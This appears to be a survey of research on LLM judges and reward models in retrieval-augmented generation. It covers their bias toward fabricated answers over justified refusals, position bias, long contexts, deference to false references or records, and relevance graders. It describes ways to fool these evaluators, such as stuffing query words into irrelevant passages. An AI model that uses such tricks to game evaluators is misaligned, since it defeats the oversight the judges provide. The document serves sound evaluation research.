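Judges often reached the right verdict for the wrong reason. Xu and colleagues had GPT-4o read the explanations of six judges and check whether each correct verdict rested on the intended criterion. Counting only the verdicts that passed this check lowered accuracy by about 20 points on average. The judges' reasons mostly matched the intended criterion for refusals and faithfulness, but did so much less often for completeness and conciseness. The check depends on GPT-4o's judgment, and a model's explanation may not reflect how it reached its verdict.

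A majority vote of three judges rarely beat the best of the three. The judges' agreement barely exceeded 0.2 even on the best split, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is full agreement.

### The preference for answering over refusing

Ordinary reward models did worst on the unanswerable questions. Coman and colleagues ran four such models on ContextualJudgeBench in 2025. The table compares their results with scores for models from the same families on the abstention pairs of RAG-RewardBench. All figures are percentages of correct choices, and guessing gives 50%.

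| Reward model | ContextualJudgeBench, answerable | ContextualJudgeBench, unanswerable | RAG-RewardBench, abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Llama-8B v0.2 | 92.8 | 8.0 | 70.5 |
| Skywork-Gemma-27B | 88.8 | 23.2 | 80.6 to 82.9, by version |
| InternLM2-7B | 78.8 | 12.4 | 66.4 |
| InternLM2-20B | 84.4 | 31.2 | 71.4 |

Skywork-Llama-8B picked the justified refusal in 20 of the 250 unanswerable pairs (8.0%), far below the 50% expected from guessing. Excluding ties, it preferred the substantive answer in about 93% of the answerable pairs and 92% of the unanswerable ones, so its choice hardly depended on whether the context contained an answer. If such a model selected answers in a RAG system, it would usually choose a made-up answer over a correct statement that the evidence was missing.

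Xu and colleagues give a much better figure for this model in an appendix, 59.2%, which is probably a copying error because all nine numbers in that row are identical to those for DeepSeek-R1. The two papers' figures for the 27B model are similar, at 20.8% and 23.2%.

The likely cause, Coman and colleagues argue, is that general preference data contain too few examples in which a refusal is the better answer. Comparisons with base models support this. Before any training as a judge, Llama 3.1 8B had a consistent accuracy of 43.2% on the unanswerable split, meaning that it chose correctly in both answer orders. Two judges built on it, SFRJudge-8B and Atla Selene, scored only 22.0% and 26.4%, although both improved greatly on answerable questions. Coman and colleagues also compare the 43.2% with the reward model's 8.0%, but the latter doesn't require the right choice in both orders, so the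 real fall is larger than it looks. Their own reward models, trained on RAG pairs that included justified refusals, scored between 66% and 83%.

The abstention scores on RAG-RewardBench show that the preference isn't fixed, because the same kinds of reward model choose the abstaining answer there most of the time. The two benchmarks use different kinds of wrong answer. In RAG-RewardBench's published example, which asks who composed "I Bet", the rejected answer guesses Richard Rodgers and then concedes that none of the sources mention the song. For ContextualJudgeBench, Xu and colleagues told a model to reason step by step and not to say that it didn't know. Asked how much lower one New Hampshire lake lies than another, it supplied both elevations from outside the context and calculated a difference of six feet. The benchmark counts that answer as wrong, whether or not the elevations are right,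 because nothing in the context supports it. Reward models may reject a weak guess but still choose a confident calculation over abstaining.

Changing an LLM judge's instructions can reverse its preference between answers and refusals. Under the full list of criteria, Atla Selene scored 74.4% on answerable questions and 26.4% on unanswerable ones. When Xu and colleagues told it to judge only whether a refusal was justified, the scores became 8.4% and 88.4%. It went from favouring answers to favouring refusals, and did not separate the two cases well under either prompt. o1's scores changed very little, from 96.0% and 48.4% to 94.8% and 47.2%. A test should include both kinds of question, because a developer who uses only unanswerable ones could mistake a judge that always prefers refusals for one with good judgment.

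### Comparing scores that have different chance levels

Coman and colleagues report average scores on ContextualJudgeBench of 59.7% for the reward model Skywork-Gemma-27B and 55.3% for o1. These scores are not directly comparable because o1 must choose correctly in both orders of the answers, so random choices would score 25% for o1 and 50% for the reward model. If each model reliably picks the better answer for some pairs and chooses at random for the rest, o1 reliably picks it for about 40% of pairs and the reward model for about 19%. Xu and colleagues made a more direct comparison by counting only one order for the judges. o1 scored 66.2% in the better of its two runs, and the 27B reward model scored 59.3% in their run.

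The 25% baseline assumes that a judge guesses independently each time. A judge that always prefers the longer answer picks the same one in both orders, so if the longer answer is better in half the pairs, it gets 50% without reading the context. The appropriate baseline depends on how often swapping the answers changes a judge's verdict. *CLM-as-a-Judge* (Nandakishore, October 2026) measured this on general benchmarks. Swapping changed 21.9% of the verdicts of Qwen3-8B, a small generative judge, but only 0.2% of those of a reward model that scored answers one at a time. The newest judges can be almost as consistent. In Subramanian's November 2026 tests on JudgeBench, GPT-5.6 with reasoning changed 1.4% of its verdicts, although the cheaper Claude Haiku 5.5 changed 29.3%.

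### Long contexts

The prompts in the conflict pairs average about 1,700 tokens (a token is roughly three quarters of a word) and the contexts in ContextualJudgeBench about 1,000, but many RAG systems retrieve much more. In *LongRM*, Tang, Ji and colleagues (2025) built Long-RewardBench, which has contexts of up to 128,000 tokens, and first used it to test four generative judges with 8 to 70 billion parameters. With less than 1,000 tokens of context, most of them did well, and Skywork-Critic-70B was right on nearly all questions about a single document. At 4,000 tokens, all four scored below 50%.

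Accuracy well below 50% on a choice between two answers suggests a problem other than poor judgment. Tang and colleagues found that with long inputs, the judges often failed to follow the required output format or gave an explanation that contradicted their verdict. Llama 3.3 70B scored 0% on synthetic reasoning tasks at 128,000 tokens, which looks more like broken output than a wrong choice every time.

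RAG-RewardBench also gives some reason to doubt that judgment itself collapses at 4,000 tokens. Skywork-Critic-70B got 85.9% of the benchmark's 262 helpfulness pairs right, and 78 of those pairs have prompts that average 6,435 tokens. If it had guessed on those 78, it would have needed to get practically all the others right to reach that total. RAG-RewardBench only required it to name the better answer, whereas Long-RewardBench also requires an explanation. Xu and colleagues likewise found no sudden collapse, though accuracy tends to decline as contexts grow.

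The labels in Long-RewardBench come from automatic metrics, such as ROUGE-L for summaries, which measures how much of the wording matches a reference text. A judge that prefers a better summary worded differently from the reference gets no credit. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a leading model in 2025, chose correctly in 65.4% of the pairs on long documents and 49.5% of those on citations. It is hard to tell how much of the shortfall is due to the model rather than the labels.

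Newer models do much better. In November 2026 Subramanian ran 243 of the benchmark's pairs, with contexts of 4,000 to 64,000 tokens, showing the two answers in only one order. GPT-5.6 chose correctly in 81.3% of the pairs without reasoning and 82.7% with it. Claude Haiku 5.5 reached 73.0% and Claude Opus 5.5 71.8%, although Opus scored 94.7% on JudgeBench, where the prompts are much shorter. With reasoning, GPT-5.6's accuracy fell only from 84.7% at 4,000 tokens to 80.5% at 32,000.

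### How far the results still apply

RAG-RewardBench and ContextualJudgeBench do not seem to have comparable scores for 2026 models. The RAG-RewardBench results date from late 2024 and the ContextualJudgeBench results from 2025, many of them for models released in 2024. Current models have more knowledge and reason better, so they would probably do better, especially on the conflict pairs. It is less clear that they would recognise justified refusals, since that failure seems to come from what the training data reward rather than from a lack of ability.

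A high score on a general benchmark doesn't show that a reward model will do well on RAG-RewardBench. Nandakishore measured 97.6% for Skywork-Reward-V2-8B, a recent reward model, on the general benchmark RewardBench. But according to Jin and colleagues, the reward models of 2024 already exceeded 90% in general settings, and the best of them scored only 78.3% on RAG-RewardBench.

The answers in the two benchmarks are also ageing. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025), judges trained on answers from older, weaker models became less accurate when judging answers from newer, stronger ones. A fine-tuned judge that can reject Llama 3.1 8B's muddled answer about Mount Glencoe may have more trouble with a fluent, self-consistent false answer from a 2026 model.

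## Experiments that change the text a judge is given

A judge that picks the true answer about Ben Nevis may have used the passages or relied only on what it learned in training. Researchers can distinguish the two by keeping the question and answer fixed and changing only the accompanying text. In such experiments, some judges mistakenly reject an answer that matches the reference in their prompt, because the false reference contradicts what they learned in training. Others make the opposite mistake and pass an outdated citation because a record lists the document as current, although they detect the problem when the record is absent.

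### Judges that override the text

Many evaluations show the judge a reference answer, the one a dataset records as correct, and ask whether a new answer agrees with it. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced the references with false ones in four question sets: NQ-Open (questions people typed into Google), PopQA (facts about people, places and works), SciQ (science exam questions) and FreshQA (questions whose answers change at different speeds). For each question, they had one answer that matched the true reference and one that matched the false reference. Thirteen LLM judges then graded each answer against each reference.

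The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts on SciQ for four of the judges. The false reference here was a random answer of the same type from elsewhere in the dataset.

| Reference | Answer | Right verdict | GPT-4o | Qwen-2.5-72B | Qwen-3-4B, thinking | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | Correct | 96.3 | 99.4 | 99.9 | 99.8 |
| True | False | Incorrect | 97.6 | 85.5 | 96.7 | 95.2 |
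| False | True | Incorrect | 85.5 | 23.1 | 24.0 | 91.8 |
| False | False | Correct | 14.0 | 47.1 | 92.7 | 98.8 |

The right verdict depends only on whether the answer agrees with the reference. Let *a* stand for the reference and *b* for the answer, each of which is either original (*o*) or swapped (*s*). If p(*a*, *b*) is the share of questions on which a judge gives the right verdict for that pairing, its accuracy under reference *a* is

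$$\mathrm{ACC}^a = \frac{p(a, o) + p(a, s)}{2}$$

and the gap that Lee and colleagues report is

$$\mathrm{RPAG} = \mathrm{ACC}^o - \mathrm{ACC}^s$$

A judge that only compared the answer with the reference would have a gap of zero. A judge that ignored the reference and graded by truth would be right on every pairing with a true reference and wrong on every pairing with a false one, so its gap would be 100 points. A judge that either accepted every answer or rejected every answer when the reference was false would score 50% on those pairings.

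GPT-4o's accuracy on SciQ fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, mostly because it rejected nearly everything once the reference was false. (Its two true-reference figures in the table average 97.0%, not 98.5%, so one of the published numbers is probably wrong.) The small "thinking" Qwen model, which reasons at length before it answers, instead accepted nearly everything. Qwen-2.5-72B came closest to grading by truth, with an accuracy of 35.1%. GPT-5's accuracy fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%.

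In the last row of the table, the reference and the answer are both false but agree with each other, as with the swapped passage about Bobby Moore's citizenship. A judge that scored only faithfulness would treat these pairs the same as the true pairs in the first row. GPT-4o accepted 96.3% of the true pairs and 14.0% of the false ones, so its verdicts strongly reflected whether the pair was true, which was irrelevant to the task. GPT-5 accepted 99.8% and 98.8%, so truth made almost no difference to its verdicts. GPT-5 is the better judge by this experiment's rules, but with the same prompt it would be useless for detecting a false reference.

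Some of the random swaps are absurd, such as changing Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book* from Shere Khan to Bing Russell. In a second version of the experiment, GPT-5 wrote plausible falsehoods instead, such as naming Jens Lehmann rather than Gianluigi Buffon as the best goalkeeper of the 2006 World Cup. Lee and colleagues kept a plausible falsehood only if all 13 judges, including GPT-5, rejected it when asked directly. GPT-5 still followed these false references when judging.

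GPT-4o overrode the plausible falsehoods much less often, rejecting 20% to 40% of the answers that matched them, depending on the dataset, compared with 57% to 86% for the random swaps. Errors in retrieved passages tend to be plausible, like the one about Lehmann. Even a judge that readily overrides its reference would therefore miss most of them if it treated passages the way GPT-4o treated references.

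Lee and colleagues conclude that greater model capacity does not remove the problem, and their results support this for models that answer without extended reasoning. On NQ-Open, for instance, random swaps lowered Qwen-3-4B's score by 23.7 points and the larger Qwen-3-30B's by 28.9. But among the thinking versions of the same models, the gap on SciQ shrank from 40.0 points at 4 billion parameters to 13.8 at 30 billion, and GPT-5's gap was at most 2.8 points on any dataset. It is therefore defensible to say that size alone does not help, but not that stronger judges are no better.

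Prompting an ordinary model to reason does not replace training it to reason. When Lee and colleagues told GPT-4o to explain its reasoning before giving a verdict, its gap on the random SciQ swaps grew from 48.7 to 66.2 points. They read 50 of the explanations that had turned a right verdict into a wrong one, and in all 50 the judge relied on its own knowledge over the reference. With plausible swaps, however, reasoning reduced the gap on all four datasets.

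Judges can also fail to follow the rules they are given. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, tested 13 models as judges of whether a user's request is safe. They wrote a standard safety policy and two variants. One variant classified any mention of self-harm as safe and any mention of sexual content as unsafe. The other classified every mention of a sensitive topic as unsafe, even neutral information. On 779 prompts in French, Arabic, Japanese and Korean, the variants should have changed over 15% of the verdicts, but the judges changed only about 5%. Removing the standard policy from the prompt barely changed accuracy, which suggests that the judges had not needed it.

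The judges had less trouble with a policy unrelated to safety. When the prompt defined ball sports as unsafe and everything else as safe, most of them classified every sports text correctly. But the Claude models and the small Tiny Aya misclassified 15% to 45% of the texts that were harmful by ordinary standards but safe under the sports rule.

### Judges that defer to the text

An outdated document, such as the 2006 article on bird flu, is harder to recognise than an absurd reference. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, studied outdated documents using internet standards. The Internet Engineering Task Force publishes these standards as numbered documents called RFCs, and a public index records which RFC replaced which, and when. Shah et al. drew 48 replacements from the index.

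Every question has the form "As of [date], which document specifies [topic]?", and the answer being judged cites one RFC. In one example, the answer cites RFC 6312, a July 2011 document on IPv6 in mobile networks. RFC 6342 replaced it a month later, so the citation is wrong for a question about October 2026. The judge sees the titles, dates and abstracts of both documents. Shah and colleagues deleted any sentence in the abstracts that announces the replacement, so the judge has to infer it.

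They paired each outdated citation with three correct ones, so that a judge could not do well simply by distrusting old documents.

| Item | What the answer cites | Right verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Fault | The old RFC, for a date after its replacement | Flag |
| Control | The new RFC, for the same date | Pass |
| Date control | The old RFC, for a date before the new one existed | Pass |
| Decoy | An old RFC that a newer one updates but does not replace | Pass |

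Each date control keeps the answer used in the fault but changes the date in the question. In a pilot, Qwen 2.5 32B flagged 42 of the 48 faults but also 43 of the 48 date controls, so it was flagging old documents whatever date the question gave. The decoys catch a judge that treats any newer document on the same subject as a replacement for the older one.

A fault counts as caught only if the judge names the cited RFC and objects that it has been replaced. This rule matters because three of the four judges in the main experiment raised some objection to about 40% of the controls, usually about something other than whether the RFC was current.

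Shah and colleagues then added one line to the prompt, taken from an amendment record that lists each document's status on the date in question. With a correct record, the judges caught 47 or 48 of the 48 faults. A simple program that looks up the status would catch all 48. In another test, they removed half the replacements from the record, so the line wrongly reported the old RFC as in force for the 24 affected faults.

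The table shows how many of these 24 faults each judge caught, followed by how many false alarms the judge raised on the 48 decoys. The record has the same content in the last three columns.

| Judge | Both texts, no record | Record says "in force" | Same line, labelled an unverified note | Same line, with a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 / 6 | 1 / 0 | 18 / 4 | 22 / 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 / 8 | 9 / 0 | 24 / 10 | 23 / 8 |
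| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 / 9 | 9 / 4 | 17 / 9 | 17 / 7 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 / 6 | 0 / 0 | 2 / 1 | 5 / 1 |

One wrong line made Gemini miss 22 faults that it had caught from the texts alone. Its total across all 48 faults fell from 43 to 25, one more than the lookup program would catch with the same damaged record. A true line also lowered detection. With a line stating only, and correctly, that no replacement was recorded, the four judges caught just 6, 10, 11 and 0 of the 24.

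With only 24 faults, the results could depend on which links the researchers removed, so they repeated the test with a second random selection, half of which was also in the first. The judges again caught fewer faults with the record than without it, by 7 to 18, and no judge caught a fault with the record that it had missed without it.

The judge was warned that the record was incomplete and that an "in force" entry could therefore be wrong. With this warning, Gemini and GPT-5.5 recovered nearly all the catches they had lost. Claude recovered 7 of the 8 it had lost and caught one fault it had missed from the texts alone, but its change was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Gemma recovered only 5. The warning also caused more false alarms on the decoys. GPT-5.5 caught 14 more outdated citations but also flagged 8 valid ones. Whether the warning is worthwhile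 depends on the collection, because most alarms will be false if partially updated documents are far more common than replaced ones.

Shah and colleagues argue that a judge that weighed the record against the texts would have no reason to flag more decoys after the warning. This seems too strong. The line reads "in force" both for a decoy and for a fault with a missing link, so a judge that learns the line is unreliable should rely more on the texts in both cases. Bayes' rule determines how much more. If the record omits half of all replacements, it lists every valid document and half of the replaced ones as in force, so the line should halve the odds that a document has been replaced. A judge that is 90% sure from the texts that a document has been replaced should go from odds of 9 to 1 to odds of 4.5 to 1, or about 82%, and still flag the citation. A judge at 50% should drop to 33% and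 let it pass. An ideal judge would therefore still flag the citations it was confident about, but fewer of those it was unsure about. The judges did not know how many replacements were missing, and without the warning they had no particular reason to suspect any were, so their trust in the record was not unreasonable.

For nearly all the missed faults, the judges returned a plain pass and gave no sign of noticing the contradiction. In a follow-up, Shah and colleagues let the judges report that the record and the evidence disagree. Gemini used this option on 14 of the 24 faults, Gemma on 3, GPT-5.5 on 2 and Claude on none. At least for Gemini, a pass can hide a conflict that the model would have reported if the reply format had allowed it.

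When the judges caught replaced documents from the texts alone, they may also have relied on repeated wording rather than an understanding of replacement. An RFC that replaces another usually repeats much of its title and abstract, whereas one that only updates it does not repeat the abstract. All the decoys that the judges flagged had nearly the same title as the newer document. When a replacement had a different title, the number caught ranged from 13 of 15 for GPT-5.5 down to 2 of 15 for Gemma. The bird flu article is closer to this harder case, since news that a trial has ended is unlikely to reuse the headline that announced the trial.

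### Supplying, withholding and mixing sources

*Eval-Pair Matrix* (Selvam and Ghosh, 2026) measured how well judges use an accurate and complete source, which neither experiment above shows. Selvam and Ghosh gave the generator and the judge different versions of the same passages. They had a language model change one fact consistently throughout the passages for each of 300 questions. For example, it changed the rise in attendance at women's professional basketball games in the player Caitlin Clark's first season from 48% to 35%. Three generators (GPT-5.4, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash) answered from the altered passages. The same three models then judged every answer against the original passages, without being told that anything had changed.

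On the 275 questions that passed all quality checks, the judges caught 84.6% of the answers that had followed the altered passages. They missed the rest even though they were given the correct figure and no competing false text. When they flagged an answer, they pointed to one of the altered passages at least 94% of the time.

Selvam and Ghosh mainly tested whether models are lenient towards their own answers, and found little sign of it. When the models judged the same answer, the one that had written it caught the planted error 0.5 percentage points less often than the other two (95% interval for the difference, −2.7 to +1.7). The judges also appeared to raise 209 false alarms on answers that had avoided the planted error. A human reviewer checked 25 of these and found no real false alarms. In 22, the judge had correctly spotted a different error.

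These results don't measure whether judges can detect false passages, because the judges never saw any. If they had read the altered passages, as a judge in an ordinary RAG system would, an answer of 35% would have matched the evidence.

Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), of the company Hosho, varied the judge's material more widely in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*. Their main judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash. The basic comparison runs the same judge on the same text with and without the source document. They tested three judges on 1,100 claims from LLM-AggreFact, a collection of claims that people have checked against documents. Balanced accuracy (the average of the share of errors caught and the share of correct items passed, where 0.5 is chance) was 0.565 to 0.587 without the document and 0.775 to 0.795 with it. The most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, but the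 price made far less difference than the document did.

On news summaries, giving the judge the source article mainly reduced how often it flagged correct sentences. Without the article, the judge flagged 93% of the false sentences and 80% of the correct ones. With the article, those shares fell to 84% and 31%. When Kumar and colleagues also gave the judge an accurate human-written summary of the same article, the share of correct sentences flagged rose to 70%, and 82% of the gain in precision disappeared. The judge seems to have treated whatever the human summary left out as unsupported, even when the article supported it.

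A reference had the opposite effect on questions with a single right answer. On 500 pairs of answers from HaluEval, a test of whether models can spot made-up statements, the judge's balanced accuracy was 0.852 with the relevant background text and 0.919 with only the correct answer. So an accurate text can mislead a judge that treats it as complete, which could happen in RAG when a retrieved passage is true but partial.

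In another experiment, the judge received passages that belonged to a different question. It raised 20.9 false alarms per error-free answer, compared with 12.4 with no source and 7.5 with the correct one. The wrong passages were irrelevant to the answer rather than false, although the paper calls them plausible, so this result shows how the judge reacts to a failed retrieval, not to a passage with a mistake in it. Placing the correct source among up to ten irrelevant documents did much less harm, reducing the share of errors found by 2 to 5 percentage points. With only the three sentences closest to each claim, about 11% of the text, the judge found 98% as many errors as with the full source, but raised slightly more false alarms.

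Some of these figures depend on a second language model to decide whether a complaint matches a human-marked error, but the LLM-AggreFact and HaluEval results do not. The researchers tested 81 predictions that they had fixed in advance, and 32 met their thresholds. The measurements are therefore more convincing than the general theory of regulation that the researchers used to derive many of the predictions.

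A judge without the source can also make answers worse if a generator revises them based on the judge's complaints. In one test, the tasks had requirements that a program can check, but the judge did not see them. One round of revision based on its complaints lowered the share of requirements met from 84% to 70%, while telling the generator to revise without giving it any complaints raised the share to 87%. In a test closer to RAG, the judge saw the question but not the background text. Correct answers fell from 77% to 73% with the complaints and to 74% with only an instruction to revise, so the complaints themselves did little extra harm.

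### Why judges override in one case and defer in another

Differences between models cannot fully explain why the damaged record changed verdicts while false references often did not, because Qwen 2.5 32B showed both results. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, its accuracy on SciQ fell from 95.0% to 45.7% when random false references replaced the true ones. In Shah and colleagues' pilot, the damaged record reduced its catches from 22 to 9 of 24. Those catches meant little, since the model objected to nearly every old document, but the record still changed its verdicts.

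Strong prior knowledge is the best-supported explanation for why judges override the reference they are given. To test it, Lee and colleagues took questions on which a judge disagreed with the dataset and used the judge's own answer as the swapped reference. The gap fell to nearly zero, so judges can follow a swapped reference but fail to when it contradicts their prior knowledge. The gap was also smaller for facts that change quickly, which models are less likely to have memorised firmly, although this comparison involves different questions and is only a correlation.

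Alloula and colleagues found a similar pattern in safety judging. They gave judges explanations of slang and events that postdate July 2024, and the average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose by 0.06. Explanations of regional terms that were probably already in the models' training data did not consistently help. Across both sets of prompts, judges changed their verdicts more often when the words were rare on the web.

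Weak knowledge of the documents could also explain the deference to the amendment record. In the pilot, when Gemini saw only the citation, it identified the replacement in 11 of 24 faults, so it had not memorised the status of most of these documents. But Shah and colleagues did not compare famous standards with obscure ones, so this explanation remains conjecture. It is also incomplete, because the conclusion that the record displaced was often one the judge could draw from the two texts alone.

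How strongly the text conflicts with the judge's knowledge seems to matter too. All 13 of Lee and colleagues' judges rejected the plausible falsehoods when asked directly, yet most followed them fairly well when given them as references. A judge may be fairly sure that Lehmann did not win the award but certain that Bing Russell is not Mowgli's enemy. By Bayes' rule, the same reference could then outweigh the first belief but not the second. No one measured the judges' confidence, so this explanation is also a guess.

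**Apparent authority.** Shah and colleagues tested the effect of apparent authority by presenting the same line as an official-looking record and as an unverified note. Changing the label raised GPT-5.5's catches from 9 to 24 and Gemini's from 1 to 18. Authority cannot explain everything, though. Lee and colleagues called the reference the "gold target" in their prompt, which sounds at least as authoritative as a record lookup, and GPT-4o overrode it anyway. Lee and colleagues did not try labelling the false references as unverified.

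A related possibility is that judges favour whatever is easiest to compare. A status line is short and explicit, whereas a judge must read two abstracts to infer a replacement. Kumar and colleagues suggest a similar explanation, which they call an interpretation, for why the human summary outweighed the article. The results of relabelling the record count somewhat against this explanation, because the line remained just as short and explicit. A proper test would have to vary the line's length and position.

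Several experiments changed the judge's instructions. In one, Lee and colleagues told GPT-4o to rely only on the reference and ignore outside knowledge, and its gap on random SciQ swaps fell from 48.7 to 34.1 points.

In a cleaner test, Alloula and colleagues kept the content of each altered safety policy but removed every mention of safety, and had the judges sort prompts into classes 1 and 2. The number of verdicts that changed with the policy more than doubled. Evidently the judges could already apply the policies, but the words "safe" and "unsafe" had led them to use the definitions they learned in training instead.

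The words "correct" and "incorrect" may have had the same effect on Lee and colleagues' judges. "Correct" ordinarily means true, so the wording could lead a judge to call a false answer incorrect whatever the reference says. They could have tested this easily by asking for "match" or "no match" instead, but they did not report doing so. Shah and colleagues ask the judge whether the answer is valid on a certain date without specifying how much to trust the record, so the judge can treat the record as decisive.

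Newer models may follow the supplied text more than older ones do. GPT-5 followed false references that GPT-4o rejected, and the later GPT-5.5 often followed the damaged record. This tendency would help a judge check faithfulness but make it worse at detecting false passages, unless the prompt asks about truth. The evidence is limited because no recent model was tested in both experiments.

To separate these explanations, researchers could show one judge the same false passage with and without a label casting doubt on it, asking it to assess either agreement with the passage or truth. They could also vary how well known the fact is. Selvam and Ghosh's 275 sets of altered passages, each with its true original, are suitable for this. They showed the altered versions only to the generators, and the next step would be to show them to the judges.

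## Asking models to grade the passages themselves

A system can also grade the passages before the generator reads them. Most graders measure relevance, usefulness or sufficiency, and a false passage can get the highest scores on all three. Grading the source's authority has worked better. In a small 2026 test, it raised the accuracy of the final answers by 6 to 18 percentage points. But a reputable source can also be wrong or out of date, like the 2006 BBC article.

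### Early graders in Self-RAG and Corrective RAG

*Self-RAG* (2023) describes a generator that grades retrieved passages. It labels each one relevant or irrelevant, depending on whether the passage "provides useful information" for the task. It also labels its own output, including whether the passage supports it. The generator learned this labeling indirectly from GPT-4. According to *Bridging the Long-Tail Gap* (2026), the developers had GPT-4 annotate examples, trained a smaller critic model to imitate GPT-4, and used the critic to add labels to the generator's more than 150,000 training examples.

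*Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2024), or CRAG, uses a fine-tuned version of the small language model T5-large as a separate grader. The grader reads the question with one passage at a time and gives a relevance score between −1 and 1. On PopQA, if at least one passage scores above 0.59, CRAG keeps the passages and labels the result "Correct", although this only means that a passage looks relevant. If all score below −0.99, it discards them and searches the web. Otherwise, it combines the passages with web results.

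*Open-Source Reproduction and Explainability Analysis of Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Yalavarthi, 2026) examined nine of the grader's decisions with SHAP, which estimates how much each word contributes to a score. The grader mostly matched names. For a question about Henry Feilden's occupation, the word "Henry" raised the score of a passage about him and sharply lowered the score of a passage about mitochondria. A correct passage about who directed *Titanic* scored low, perhaps because film titles were rare in the grader's training data.

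Nine decisions are weak evidence, but the wider results are consistent with them. On science questions, which rarely name a person, the grader put 88.3% in the middle category. On questions about religion, it usually rated at least one passage highly, yet only 5.0% of the final answers were right. Yalavarthi suggests that these passages were on topic but didn't contain the answer.

### Relevance

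Relevance has the best human labels, because researchers have long needed them to evaluate search engines. In the TREC evaluations, assessors from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology grade each passage from 0 to 3. A passage gets 0 if it has nothing to do with the query, 1 if it is related but doesn't answer it, 2 if it has some answer, and 3 if it is dedicated to the query and contains the exact answer. Grades 2 and 3 usually count as relevant. Assessors don't have to check whether the answer is true.

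In *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant*, Alaofi, Scholer and colleagues (2025) had nine LLMs grade 4,222 passages that the assessors had already graded. The table shows the results, in percent, for four of the LLMs with a simple prompt. The assessors judged 33% of the passages relevant.

| Model | Passages it called relevant | Assessors agreed when it said relevant | Assessors agreed when it said not relevant |
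|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32 | 69 | 84 |
| GPT-4 | 53 | 56 | 92 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 61 | 49 | 92 |
| Command-R+ | 84 | 39 | 98 |

A model's judgment that a passage was irrelevant was therefore more trustworthy than its judgment that one was relevant. If a system kept only the passages that Claude 3 Opus called relevant, the assessors would consider about half of them irrelevant. This problem is not visible in overall agreement scores. By one common measure, most of the larger models agreed with the assessors about as well as human judges agree with each other.

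Many of the irrelevant passages that the models wrongly accepted repeated the query's words. On average, the irrelevant passages that GPT-4o accepted contained 81% of the query's words, compared with 71% for those it rejected. Alaofi and colleagues then inserted query words into random and irrelevant passages, and found that this strongly influenced the models' labels.

*When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (Yu, Li et al., 2026) measured such errors in four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. In yes-or-no relevance judgments, the models wrongly rated 19% to 45% of passages relevant and 2% to 11% irrelevant. They were almost as confident when they wrongly rated a passage relevant as when they did so correctly, so their confidence did not help identify these errors.

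When the models compared two passages of different quality, swapping the order changed 24% to 45% of their choices. When they chose the same passage both times, they were right in 85% to 93% of cases. A system could therefore compare each pair in both orders and ignore the verdicts that change, though this doubles the number of comparisons.

Yu and colleagues also added one sentence to the start of irrelevant passages. For the query "do goldfish grow", the sentence was either the query itself or an answer that used none of the query's words ("These orange cyprinids continue to increase in size..."). With the query added, Gemma gave most of the irrelevant passages the top grade, while Mistral and Qwen mostly did not. Most models gave the passages with an added answer only a middling grade. Shortening a passage without changing its meaning tended to lower its grade.

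These are small models, and stronger ones may make fewer such errors, but a system that grades every passage for every question has good reason to use a small, cheap model. LLMs are also less reliable on queries that are ambiguous, seek a definition or concern policy, according to *Query-Document Dense Vectors for LLM Relevance Judgment Bias Analysis* (2026).

Inflated grades do less harm if a system only needs to rank documents. *NormasTCU* (2026), which tested LLM labels on Brazilian Portuguese documents, also found a bias towards calling documents relevant. The labels still seemed good enough for comparing search systems by metrics that reward putting relevant documents near the top, but they were inadequate for metrics that only count the relevant documents among the first ten.

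Developers can also train a reward model on relevance labels. Nguyen, Chin and Tai (2024), in *Reward-RAG*, had GPT-4o grade three to five passages for each of 9,000 questions as not relevant, moderately relevant or highly relevant. They then trained a model to reproduce the grades by minimising

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[(r(q, d) - w)^2\right]$$

where *r*(*q*, *d*) is the model's score for passage *d* and question *q*, and *w* is the grade. Like other training on absolute ratings, this fixes the general level of the scores, but the level reflects relevance, not truth.

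GPT-4o's grades weren't very reliable either. In a check on 50 questions, they were 70% accurate when the prompt contained ten graded examples and 83% accurate when it broke the task into steps. With the ten-example prompt, one of the most common errors was giving credit to a passage that mentioned the right answer in an unrelated context.

Nguyen and colleagues used the reward model to choose training examples for a retriever. On Natural Questions, the retriever's score for placing relevant passages near the top rose from 41.7 to 60.0, and GPT-4 answered 50.9% of the questions correctly with its passages, compared with 40.3% without retrieval. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, GPT-4 scored 64.5% with the passages and 83.9% without them. The figures without retrieval seem to come from other teams' tests, so differences in prompts may explain part of the gap.

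### Usefulness

A passage is useful if it helps a generator answer the question. The usefulness label can come from a model that grades the passage, as in Self-RAG, or from how well a generator answers when given the passage.

Asking for usefulness instead of relevance can make a judge more lenient. When one of Alaofi and colleagues' prompts asked how useful a passage would be for writing a report, GPT-4o accepted 41% of passages instead of 32%, and three of the other four leading models also accepted more. The researchers compared the verdicts with relevance labels, so some of the additional acceptances may have been reasonable.

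Another method has the judge write a provisional answer from all the passages, then score each passage by how much it helps to answer the question. This method is weak when most of the passages repeat the same error, because the provisional answer will probably repeat it too, and the false passages may then get the highest scores.

Kim and Thorne used DPO to train a context filter on pairs of summaries of the same passage. A language model wrote both summaries. Its prompt included the question and the correct answer for the preferred summary, but omitted one of them for the rejected summary. The filter learned to write summaries like the preferred ones. Kim and Thorne assumed the preferred summary in each pair was more useful because the model had more information when writing it, but no one checked whether it was.

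On Natural Questions, the filter cut the average passage from 147 tokens to 30 or 42, depending on what the rejected version's prompt lacked. Exact answers fell from 59.6% to 52.8% and 49.9%, respectively. Training the model to imitate the preferred summaries, without rejected ones, gave 55.2%, and this simpler method also gave more exact answers on the other two datasets. Every original passage contained the reference answer, so the results don't show what the filter would do with a passage that gives only a wrong answer.

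### Sufficiency

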